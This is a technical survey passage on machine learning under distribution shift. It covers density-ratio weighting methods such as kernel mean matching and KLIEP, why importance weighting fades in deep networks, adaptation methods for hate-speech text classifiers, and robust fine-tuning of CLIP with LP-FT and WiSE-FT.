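### Kernel mean matching and KLIEP

Kernel mean matching chooses weights that bring the source sample as close as possible to the target sample, as measured by the MMD. Gretton and colleagues describe it in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. It has three steps:

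1. Give each source input xᵢ an unknown weight wᵢ, and call the target inputs x′ⱼ.
2. Write down the squared MMD between the weighted source sample and the target sample. Without the similarity within the target sample, which the weights cannot change, this is (1/nₛ²) Σ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/(nₛ nₜ)) Σ wᵢ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).
3. Find the weights that minimise it, subject to each weight lying between 0 and a cap B, and to their average being close to 1.

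Suppose the kernel equals 1 for two comments of the same kind and 0 otherwise. With a weight of a on plain comments and b on coded ones, the squared MMD is (0.9a − 0.5)² + (0.1b − 0.5)². It reaches zero at a = 0.556 and b = 5, the true ratios. If weights are capped at 3, b can only reach 3, and a has to rise to 0.778 to keep the average weight at 1. Coded comments would then make up 30% of the weighted training data instead of 50%.

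KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, is the method that Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in their 2008 paper. It fits a formula for the ratio:

1. Model the ratio as ŵ(x) = Σ αₗ k(x, cₗ), where the centres cₗ are target inputs and no coefficient αₗ is negative.
2. Treat ŵ(x) pₛ(x) as an estimate of the target distribution, and minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true target distribution from it. Only one part of the divergence depends on the coefficients, so this amounts to maximising the average of log ŵ(x) over the target inputs.
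3. Require ŵ to average 1 over the source inputs. Without this condition, doubling every coefficient would always improve the score.

In the example, KLIEP maximises 0.5 log a + 0.5 log b subject to 0.9a + 0.1b = 1, which again gives a = 0.556 and b = 5.

Kernel mean matching gives weights only for the source inputs in the sample, while KLIEP gives a weight function. With KLIEP, a developer can therefore compute the weight of any input and choose the kernel width that scores best on held-out target inputs. Both methods depend on a kernel, so they need a good representation of text or images.

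### The price in variance

Weighting removes bias but makes training depend on fewer examples. If every example's loss is equally noisy, the weighted average over n examples is as noisy as a plain average over

n / (source average of w²)

examples, which is the effective sample size. In the comment filter example, the source average of w² is 0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so 1,000 comments are again worth about 360, or 36% of the data. This agrees roughly with the earlier estimate of the filter's target accuracy, which had a standard error of 2.5 points. A direct sample of 360 target comments would give 2.2.

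The effective sample size shrinks quickly as more features shift. In the earlier example, comments have 1,000 independent features, each present in 50% of source comments and 55% of target comments. Each feature multiplies the average of w² by 1.01, so all 1,000 together raise it to about 21,000. A million labelled comments would then have an effective sample size of about 48, even if the developer knew the weights exactly.

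### Flattening

Flattening raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At 0 all weights are equal, and at 1 the correction is complete. The table shows the effect on 1,000 comments in the filter example:

| Exponent λ | Coded comments' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 960 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 800 |
| 0.75 | 37% | 560 |
| 1 | 50% | 360 |

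Partial correction is sometimes enough. In the earlier example, where a single cut had to approximate an interval, the weights were 1/19 and 19. Raising them to any power above 0.5 makes training prefer the cut that is right for the target. A power of 0.6 gives the same cut as full weighting, but the effective sample size is 12% of the data instead of 5.5%.

The best exponent depends on how severe the shift is, how noisy the labels are and how badly the model class fits, none of which the developer knows. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, name two common ways to choose it. One is an information criterion that Shimodaira proposed, which penalises the fit for its variance. The other is importance-weighted cross-validation, the method that set the exponent in the earlier curve-fitting experiment.

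### Why the effect fades in neural networks

When a model cannot fit all its training data, weighting the examples changes which errors it makes. A large network can often classify every training example correctly, which leaves no training errors to trade off against each other. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested what weights do in that case. They weighted examples by class rather than by input, so their experiments concern label shift, but the training procedure is the same as for covariate shift because both multiply each example's loss by a weight.

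The main experiment used convolutional networks trained to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 17 weightings from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early on, networks with a higher weight on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. The difference then shrank, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs. This was also true of images from the other eight classes and of random noise.

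The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points. The comparison favors the first figure, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks. Still, changing the weighting seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random seed.

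Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels to address the objection that weights should not matter when every image has one certain label and the network is flexible enough to learn it. The network could still fit the training set, including the wrong labels, and the weights still had little effect.

They also fine-tuned BERT on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the example weights faded here too, but slowly. In the most heavily weighted models, the share of "paraphrase" predictions took more than 100 epochs to stabilize, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A text classifier trained in the usual way therefore stops training while the example weights still influence it. The experiment did not test whether that influence is the right size.

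Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why the effect fades. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the log loss further by making its outputs larger, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the parameters. Let s be the resulting scale of the outputs, and let m be an example's margin, its score in favour of the correct label at scale 1. For large s, the example's weighted loss is about

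w × exp(−s m) = exp(−s (m − ln(w)/s))

Giving an example weight w has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln(w)/s. For a weight of 256, the reduction is 0.55 when s is 10 and 0.0055 when s is 1,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins affect the boundary, and the network approaches the largest possible margin regardless of the weights.

For linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that the distance from this final boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the guaranteed distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, which fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that models trained with different weightings converged long after training accuracy had reached 100%. If a linear model cannot separate all the data, the weights continue to affect how it fits the part it cannot separate.

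The result for networks assumes bounded weights and a network whose outputs scale with its parameters, which rules out bias terms. The experiments used small two-dimensional datasets and a network with five hidden units. The result is a plausible but unproven explanation of what happens in BERT.

### Keeping the effect

One remedy is to change the loss, because the explanation depends on a loss that falls exponentially with the margin m. If the loss fell like 1/(s m) instead, an example with a weight of 256 would count 256 times as much as an unweighted one with the same margin at any scale s, so the weights would still influence the final boundary.

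Another option is to stop s from growing, either by stopping training early or by adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation partly restored the effect of the weights in the cat and dog experiment. Dropout did not restore it. Dropout switches off random units during training but does not penalise large parameters. The weights also still had an effect after 1,000 epochs in a residual network with batch normalisation, but not when the normalisation was removed, and Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

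Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the regularisation or the stopping time, which developers set for other reasons. This is a serious problem because a developer who calculates a weight of 5 cannot know how much of it the trained network will reflect. Developers could choose these settings using weighted validation on held-out source data, but that relies on the same estimated weights. Xu and colleagues add that a stronger effect does not necessarily improve accuracy on the target, because early stopping and regularisation also change the margins.

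Removing examples works where weighting does not. When Byrd and Lipton dropped part of one class from the training set, the network labelled more images as the other class, and weighting the loss did not undo this. For covariate shift, the developer keeps each source example with a probability proportional to its weight. In the comment filter example, that means keeping all 100 coded comments and about 100 of the 900 plain ones. This gives the right mix but leaves only 200 comments, fewer than the effective sample size of 360 under weighting.

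Resampling did raise a fine-tuned text classifier's accuracy on the worst group in the CivilComments experiment by Koh and colleagues, but the resampling was again by label, not by density ratio.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment and found that the effect of the weights disappeared by about epoch 230. Vo then tested covariate shift by training networks to tell animals (cats and dogs) from vehicles (cars and trucks) while varying the mix within each group. Weighting made no difference, but all the networks, including one trained without any shift, had an accuracy of about 50%. Telling animals from vehicles should be easier than telling cats from dogs, so the set-up probably had a fault, and the result is not evidence about weighting.

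### When the theory calls for weighting

As the interval example showed, weighting changes what a model learns from unlimited data only if the model class is misspecified. Gogolashvili and colleagues add that, in kernel ridge regression, the weights need not match the density ratio if the class contains the labelling rule. In that case, the best weights are the ones that give the least variance, and these are often equal.

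Their analysis also supports clipping, which replaces every weight above a threshold D with D. Suppose the function to be learned is as rough as their theory allows and the model class is of medium richness (r = s = 1/2 in their notation). Halving the guaranteed error then takes 8 times as many labelled examples when the density ratio is bounded, and 16 times as many in the worst unbounded case they cover. Clipping can bring the factor of 16 arbitrarily close to 8 if D rises at the right rate as the sample grows. It introduces a bias that vanishes as D rises.

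These results and Byrd and Lipton's experiments both suggest that weights should matter little for a fully fine-tuned network, because the network can come close to the labelling rule. Weighting is more likely to help a simple classifier on top of a fixed representation. Even then, the developer needs enough data or some regularisation, because a linear classifier on DistilBERT's 768 features can separate almost any 769 labelled examples.

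### Weighting in a learned representation

In October 2026, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, proposed estimating the weights from a short representation instead of the full input. Their method has three stages, each with its own part of the data:

1. Train a network on labelled source data to produce a representation that depends strongly on the label. A penalty pushes its distribution towards a standard normal one.
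2. Train a domain classifier on the representations of source and target inputs, and turn its output into weights.
3. Train the final classifier on the representations with these weights.

The new weight of an input is the average of w(x) over all source inputs with the same representation. Averaging removes variation in the weights that is unrelated to the label. In the example with 1,000 shifted features, suppose the label depends on only 10 of them and the representation keeps just those. The average of w² then falls from about 21,000 to 1.1, and a million comments have an effective sample size of about 905,000 instead of 48.

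The ratio is also easier to estimate in fewer dimensions. The upper bound on the error from estimating it shrinks like m^(−β/(2β+d)), where m is the number of unlabelled inputs, β is the smoothness of the log ratio and d is the number of dimensions. With β = 2, halving this bound takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data in 10 dimensions and 2³⁸⁶ times as much in 768.

These gains require a representation that keeps everything the label depends on, because reweighting cannot recover lost information, such as the emoji in the earlier example.

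Jiao and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic datasets, three small medical tables and Office-Caltech, a set of 2,533 images in ten classes from four sources. On all six, it was 1.6 to 11.4 points more accurate than the same procedure without weights. Some of these gains are tiny. The 1.6-point gain on the breast cancer data equals one more correct answer in 64.

The results on Office-Caltech depended on how the image network started. In each row of the table, the named origin is the target and the other three are the source. "Plain" means ordinary training without weights:

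| Target | Latent weighting, random start | Plain, random start | Latent weighting, pretrained | Plain, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 76.6% | 59.2% | 85.9% | 95.8% |
| Caltech | 56.9% | 35.3% | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Webcam | 67.8% | 52.5% | 83.4% | 100.0% |
| DSLR camera | 87.5% | 71.0% | 100.0% | 91.5% |

With a network pretrained on ImageNet, latent weighting scored 10 to 17 points lower than plain training on three of the four targets. Developers today almost always start from a pretrained model, so these are the results that matter in practice. The comparison is between whole training procedures, so it does not show that the weights themselves caused the lower scores. Jiao and colleagues also point out that nobody has established covariate shift between the four origins. They did not test the method on text.

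### Averaging over exponents and unbounded ratios

Zhang and colleagues fit one linear model for each flattening exponent on a grid from 0 to 1 and average the models, rather than choosing a single exponent. They choose the mixture whose predictions on the target inputs stay close to those of the fully weighted model (exponent 1), which has the least bias, with a penalty for variance.

If the linear model is misspecified, the error of the average approaches that of the best possible mixture as the sample grows. If the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample, the mixture concentrates on exponents near 0, where 0 means ordinary unweighted training. The developer therefore does not need to know whether the model is correct. Zhang and colleagues report competitive results in simulations and one application to real data, but the method is for linear regression with a fixed number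 of features, not for classifying text or images.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* deals with ratios that have no upper limit, which most guarantees for kernel mean matching and KLIEP exclude. Its method first estimates a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of the two distributions:

φ(x) = pₜ(x) / (α pₜ(x) + (1 − α) pₛ(x))

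φ can never exceed 1/α. The method then truncates its estimate of φ just below that limit and converts it back with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ).

The truncation matters because the conversion magnifies errors. With α = 0.5, a coded comment with a weight of 5 has a relative ratio of 1.67. If that ratio is estimated as 1.8 instead, the converted weight is 9.

The guarantee requires far more unlabelled than labelled data. For the roughest ratios the theory covers, the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow with the square of the number of labelled ones. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled texts would require 100 million unlabelled texts from the source and another 100 million from the target. A large platform might have that many comments, but few other developers would. The paper proves its results for kernel regression and reports no experiments.

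## Which training methods adapt text classifiers?

Reweighting only changes how much each labelled source example counts. Other methods retrain the classifier on unlabelled target texts, model-generated labels, or source data from several places. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) compared several of these methods on three English hate speech datasets. Davidson and HatEval contain tweets, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab. They trained BERT on one dataset and tested it on another, in all six combinations. Without adaptation, the average AUROC was 0.672.

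The labelling rule also differs between these datasets. In Davidson, about 70% of the tweets that count as hateful are ones that most annotators called merely offensive. Some of the loss therefore comes from concept shift, which unlabelled texts cannot reveal.

### Continued pretraining

Models such as BERT learn from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. In an example from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), the model must fill in "pound" and "of" in a sentence about the UK's currency. Continued pretraining repeats this exercise on unlabelled target texts before the developer fine-tunes the model on labelled source texts. The model may learn from context that a new slang word is an insult, even though no labelled comment contains it.

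*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) tested whether continued pretraining helps on eight classification tasks from four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews. Pretraining on text from the domain improved performance whether labels were scarce or plentiful, and further pretraining on the task's own unlabelled texts improved it again. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports gains in every language and dataset it tested after continued pretraining on social media text in African languages. In both studies the labelled training data came from the same tasks as the test data, so the gains show that the representations improved, but not that a classifier trained on one platform works better on another.

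Shubeli and colleagues tested continued pretraining on unlabelled text from the target datasets. It raised the average AUROC from 0.672 to 0.711 and helped in all six combinations, with gains from 0.005 to 0.122. A variant that keeps predicting hidden words during classifier training reached 0.715. Each target dataset had only 2,671 to 5,000 unlabelled texts, so a platform with millions of comments might gain more.

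### Adversarial alignment

Adversarial alignment, the idea behind DANN, tries to make source and target texts look alike to the classifier. It trains three parts together:

1. A network turns each text into a representation h(x).
2. A label classifier learns to predict the labels of source texts from h(x).
3. A domain classifier learns to tell from h(x) whether a text came from the source or the target. When its training signal reaches the network, the method reverses the signal's sign, so the network learns to make the domain classifier fail.

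This reduces the distance term D in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, but it can mix up classes when their proportions differ. In the earlier example, 3% of source comments and 30% of target comments are hateful. Suppose the network initially places hateful and harmless comments in separate regions. If training uses equal numbers of source and target comments, 91% of those in the hateful region come from the target, compared with 42% in the harmless region. The domain classifier can use this difference to tell source from target, so training pushes the network to remove it, for example by moving hateful target comments into the harmless region. A filter trained on the source labels then misses those comments.

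Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, trained a small network on top of frozen pretrained models, using labelled Yelp and Amazon reviews. The targets were sentences from film reviews and from financial news. The table gives macro-F1 with and without adversarial alignment:

| Pretrained model | Film, without | Film, with | Finance, without | Finance, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
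| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.309 | 0.389 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.632 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.421 | 0.428 |
| FinBERT, pretrained on financial text | 0.856 | 0.848 | 0.902 | 0.796 |

Alignment made almost no difference on film reviews, which resemble the source. On financial news, it helped the two smaller general models and harmed FinBERT. Tran and colleagues suggest that alignment made the small network discard finance-specific features, which FinBERT had already learned to use. Adding a penalty on the MMD between source and target representations raised the smallest model's score further, to 0.637.

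The financial results are weak evidence because the test set has only 93 sentences and most scores come from a single training run. The smallest model's unadapted score of 0.309 is close to the 0.281 it would get by calling every sentence negative, so the method had an unusually poor starting point. The order of training mattered more than alignment did. The largest model scored 0.944 on financial news when Tran and colleagues adapted it to film reviews first, but 0.428 when they applied the same losses to financial news from the start. Positive examples made up about 49% of the source data and 61% of the financial data, so the experiment provides little evidence about large differences in class proportions.

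### Self-training

In self-training, a classifier labels the target texts, and the developer retrains it on its most confident labels. Shubeli and colleagues kept labels with at least 85% confidence and repeated the process for up to six rounds. The average AUROC fell from 0.672 to 0.647. The classifiers trained on HatEval did not reach 85% confidence on any target text, so self-training gave them no new training data.

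Self-training fails because it adds to the training data only texts that the classifier already labels with confidence. Correct labels teach it little, and wrong ones reinforce its mistakes. If a comment filter confidently labels coded insults "harmless", self-training gives it more coded insults with that label. Confident errors can be common under shift, as with the AI-text detector that was wrong on 31% of its near-certain predictions.

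Selecting training examples by how well models agree on them helps. Tri-training uses three classifiers and trains each one on the texts on which the other two agree. It reached 0.703, though about half of the gain came from averaging the three classifiers' predictions. When Shubeli and colleagues kept only the labels on which BERT came closest to agreeing with the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3, the average rose to 0.778.

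### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no target texts. It uses labelled source data from at least two environments, such as two platforms or two years, and looks for a predictor that is the best possible in all of them at once. The practical version minimises

Σ (Rₑ(f) + κ gₑ²)

where the sum runs over the environments e. Rₑ(f) is the average log loss in environment e, and gₑ is the rate at which that loss would change if one scaled up all the classifier's raw scores slightly. If scaling the scores up or down would improve the classifier in some environment, it is not optimal there, and the penalty is above zero. The constant κ sets the strength of the penalty.

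Suppose the wording of a review indicates the right label 80% of the time in each of two environments, while a planted word matches the label 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The planted word is also right 80% of the time overall, so a classifier that follows either cue with 80% confidence has the same total log loss, 1.00. But the classifier that follows the planted word is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. With κ = 100, its IRM penalty is 3.8, and the other classifier's is zero. If the planted word matched the label equally often in both environments, the IRM penalty would give no reason to reject the classifier that follows it.

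Grunenwald and colleagues used IRM on the shortcuts described earlier, training only a linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT. In nine tests on book reviews, news articles and film plots, they planted words or selected texts to create a shortcut, then reversed it in the test data. IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate than ordinary training in every test. On news articles with planted colour words, it reached 79.8%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. On data where the shortcut still held, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training.

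Shortcuts that carry meaning were harder to remove:

- **Gender in biographies.** Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on people of the less typical gender rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.
- **Actors' names in film reviews.** With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A misleading name still cost 14.8 points on negative reviews. On positive reviews it now raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so the classifier had started to read the name the opposite way.

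Weakening the penalty restored accuracy but left most of the classifier's sensitivity to the names.

Grunenwald and colleagues built these environments to differ in exactly the way IRM needs, and they kept the classes balanced throughout. In an anticausal task, p(y|x) changes when class proportions differ between environments, so no single predictor is best in all of them, and IRM penalises the correct predictors. Grunenwald and colleagues note that Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM on the natural shifts in WILDS.

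### Updating old training texts

Liu and colleagues proposed a method in April 2026 for the ageing classifiers they had tested on hospital notes, EU laws and preprint abstracts. The method, KARITA, gives old labelled texts newer vocabulary:

1. Flag new texts with the three scores described earlier: uncertainty, distance from the source average, and rare terms.
2. For each flagged text, retrieve the three labelled source texts with the most similar representations.
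3. Replace terms in the retrieved texts with synonyms. GPT-4o-mini picked out informative terms in the new laws and abstracts and listed older variants of them, and thesauri supplied more. For the hospital notes, privacy rules allowed only a medical thesaurus.
4. Retrain the classifier on the altered source texts with their original labels, then move on to the next batch.

For example, an old abstract about "connectionist models" might now mention "neural networks" and keep its category. The approach assumes that replacing a term with a synonym does not change the label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not handle entirely new concepts or changed label definitions.

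The table gives micro-F1 on the latest texts:

| Texts | Old classifier | After KARITA | Classifier trained on late labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 52.9 | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| EU laws | 64.5 | 73.7 | 86.1 |
| Preprint abstracts | 45.9 | 61.6 | 72.2 |

KARITA closed 43% to 60% of the gap to a classifier trained on recent labels. Self-training on the same texts changed micro-F1 by between −2.1 and +0.1 points. KARITA adapted to the unlabelled test texts, so its scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on later texts.

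Liu and colleagues also tried other ways of flagging texts. On preprint abstracts, the choice made a large difference:

| How KARITA chose texts | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 49.82 | 61.55 |
| Uncertainty only | 42.64 | 57.03 |
| Rare terms only | 29.69 | 55.51 |
| Distance between representations only | 23.00 | 52.01 |
| At random | 31.02 | 56.62 |
| No adaptation | 34.86 | 45.85 |

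Retraining on texts chosen by the distance between representations gave a lower macro-F1 than retraining on randomly chosen texts or not retraining at all. Micro-F1 still rose, so the retraining helped common categories at the expense of rare ones. Texts with unusual representations are evidently not always the most useful for retraining.

The comparison somewhat favors the full method, which had more texts to train on because the three signals together flagged about 38% of the texts, whereas distance alone flagged 10%. On hospital notes, distance alone did nearly as well as all three signals, with a macro-F1 of 51.58 compared with 52.12.

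Synonym replacement helped mainly with rare categories. Without it, macro-F1 on the abstracts fell from 49.82 to 43.74, but micro-F1 fell by only half a point.

### A few hundred labels, or a prompt

Labelling target texts requires no assumption about the kind of shift, because the new labels show how target texts map to classes. Prompting a large language model requires no labels. In the hate speech experiments, Llama 3 with a written prompt reached an average AUROC of 0.874, far above every method that adapted BERT without using Llama. BERT trained on the labels Llama assigned with high confidence reached 0.861 and takes much less compute to run.

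Shubeli and colleagues then added human labels for randomly chosen target texts:

| Training data for BERT | 200 human labels | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| Llama's labels and human labels | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.899 |

With 200 human labels, BERT did better than it did after continued pretraining or self-training, but it needed about 2,000 to outperform Llama. On HateXplain, 35% of Llama's confident labels were wrong, nearly all of them false positives, so the human labels corrected errors. At 200 labels, more elaborate ways of choosing which texts to label changed the average by less than 0.01.

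On HatEval's official test set, whose tweets differ from its training data, BERT trained on Llama's labels and 2,000 human labels scored 0.657 and 0.683, depending on the source, while Llama itself scored 0.763. Fresh labels therefore help only if the labeled texts come from the same stream as the texts the classifier will label. Llama's pretraining data may also have included the public datasets. To test for this kind of overlap on ToxiGen, another dataset, the researchers removed texts that matched the public pretraining data of a different model, OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B still scored 0.870, and BERT trained on its labels and 2,000 human labels scored 0.861.

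Typed decision models, a newer kind of model designed for classification, return a probability for each option in a question without training on the task. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared one of them, Jev, with the published classifier on each of 46 test sets. Given only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published classifier on 12 test sets, but only 4 of those were among the 38 where the published classifier had been trained on the task's labels.

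The most common cause of a shortfall was a labelling convention that was not clear from the label's name. In one hate speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev took the name literally and gave the label to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150.

Models learn such conventions from labels. On 13 tasks, Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 training labels and a few hundred more for validation, and measured how much of the gap between Jev and the published method each approach closed. Rewriting Jev's questions closed a median of 72%, and fine-tuning an encoder such as RoBERTa closed 59%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with LoRA closed 97%. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

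Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, estimated how many labels a fine-tuned model needs to overtake Jev. They compared DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, with Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that they fine-tuned with a compressed form of LoRA:

| Task | Classes | DeBERTa | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 100–250 | at most 100 |
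| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | at most 100 |
| Question type (TREC-6) | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| User intent (HWU64) | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| User intent (CLINC150) | 150 | not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, by a narrow margin |

Every model chose among at most 22 options, one of which was always correct, so the two intent tasks were easier than they would be in practice. Training and test texts also came from the same dataset, as they would for a platform that labels a sample of its own new comments. A few hundred labels are enough for a task with two or three classes, such as moderation, but 100 labels leave a third of CLINC150's classes with no examples.

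## How can vision-language models be fine-tuned without losing robustness?

Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled images can make it less robust. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Among the five, accuracy rose only on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet.

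The robustness lost in fine-tuning does not show up in source accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues made the learning rate ten times smaller, accuracy on ImageNet changed by 0.3 points and accuracy under shift changed by as much as 8 points. A developer who chooses settings based on source accuracy may therefore end up with a much less robust model.

### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) traces the loss of robustness to the start of training. Developers usually add a new output layer, called the head, with random or zero weights to a pretrained network. Full fine-tuning trains the head and the network together. While the head is still wrong, its errors change how the network represents inputs, but only inputs like those in the source data.

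Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the right output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained network already computes h = x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies h by a number v, so the best v is 1. In the source data, x₂ is always 0.

- **Linear probing** trains only the head. It finds v = 1, which is right for every input.
- **Full fine-tuning** from v = 0 changes v and the weight on x₁ together. Training ends with h = 1.27x₁ + x₂ and v = 0.79. The output for source inputs is right, because 1.27 × 0.79 = 1, but an input with only the second feature gets 0.79x₂ instead of x₂.

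If the head starts at v = 1, the source error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, or LP-FT. They compared the three methods on ten shifts, using CLIP for the four based on ImageNet and mostly other pretrained networks for the rest:

| Method | Average source accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
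|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Under distribution shift, full fine-tuning beat linear probing only on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely replicate their source datasets. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, full fine-tuning reached 52.4% accuracy and linear probing reached 70.6%.

Kumar and colleagues prove for two-layer linear networks that stopping early does not help, because the fine-tuned model has a high error on shifted inputs throughout training. In their experiments too, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and linear probing 67.1%, even when they used labels from the shifted sets to decide when to stop. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the representations of source images only 13% further than those of shifted images, which is weak support for the idea that the change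 is uneven. LP-FT moved both about 20 times less, which is stronger support for the remedy.

Starting from a random head cannot be the whole cause, because Wortsman and colleagues initialized the head with CLIP's own text vectors for the class names and their model still lost 4.8 points under shift.

Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, offer an explanation for why fine-tuning can reduce robustness even without a new classification head. They analyse a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and a fixed text encoder. In this model, fine-tuning overwrites what the image encoder had learned in the directions that the fine-tuning images cover, and leaves it unchanged in the others. In a small experiment, they trained a model on grey handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on digits whose colour nearly always indicated whether they were below 5. Its accuracy on the grey digits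 fell from 96.8% to 59.0%.

### Weight interpolation

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, is to average the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

Here θ₀ is the list of the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ is the same list after fine-tuning, and α is a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1. The result is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run. The table gives the accuracy of the large CLIP model at three points:

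| Test set | Zero-shot (α = 0) | Halfway (α = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 89.4% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 64.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 71.1% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 79.9% | 65.4% |

The halfway model (α = 0.5) beats both of the others on every test set. The best α for ImageNet gives 87.1% accuracy there. The best α for the shifted sets gives an average of 77.4% on them, compared with 76.9% for α = 0.5. A developer without target labels can therefore use 0.5 and lose little accuracy, at least on these datasets.

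The effect is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the head, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", while the fine-tuned model scores it 2 for "dog" and 2.5 for "cat". The averages are 3.5 and 1.75, so the averaged model predicts "dog", in agreement with the zero-shot model, which had the larger gap between its scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model usually had the larger gap on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

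There is no such explanation when all the layers change. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points normally gives a model no better than guessing. The method seems to work because θ₁ started from θ₀ and stayed in a region where accuracy remains high along the line between them, but nobody has proved this.

### Prompt learning and adapters

Another approach leaves CLIP's encoders fixed and trains a few added parameters. In prompt learning, these replace the words around the class name. *CoDoL* (2025) describes the best-known method, CoOp, which swaps the words "a photo of a" for trainable vectors V₁ to V_M. The text encoder turns these vectors and a class name into a text vector t for that class, and the probability of class y for image x is

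p(y|x) = exp(sim(h(x), t_y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(h(x), tₖ)/τ)

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Training adjusts only the V vectors, often with 16 labelled images per class. Some methods instead tune prompts on unlabelled test images.

An adapter is a small trainable module added to a fixed model. Cache-based adapters store the vectors of a few labelled images and add a score for each class based on how similar a new image is to them. *Calibrated Cache Model for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2024) argues that this comparison is weak because CLIP learned to compare images with texts, not with other images, and retrains it on unlabelled images.

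The learned prompts transfer to shifted images, but the gain shrinks. *ProCAP* (2026) compares methods trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, Sketch, A and R:

| Method | Year | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 2021 | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| CoOp | 2022 | 71.5% | 59.3% |
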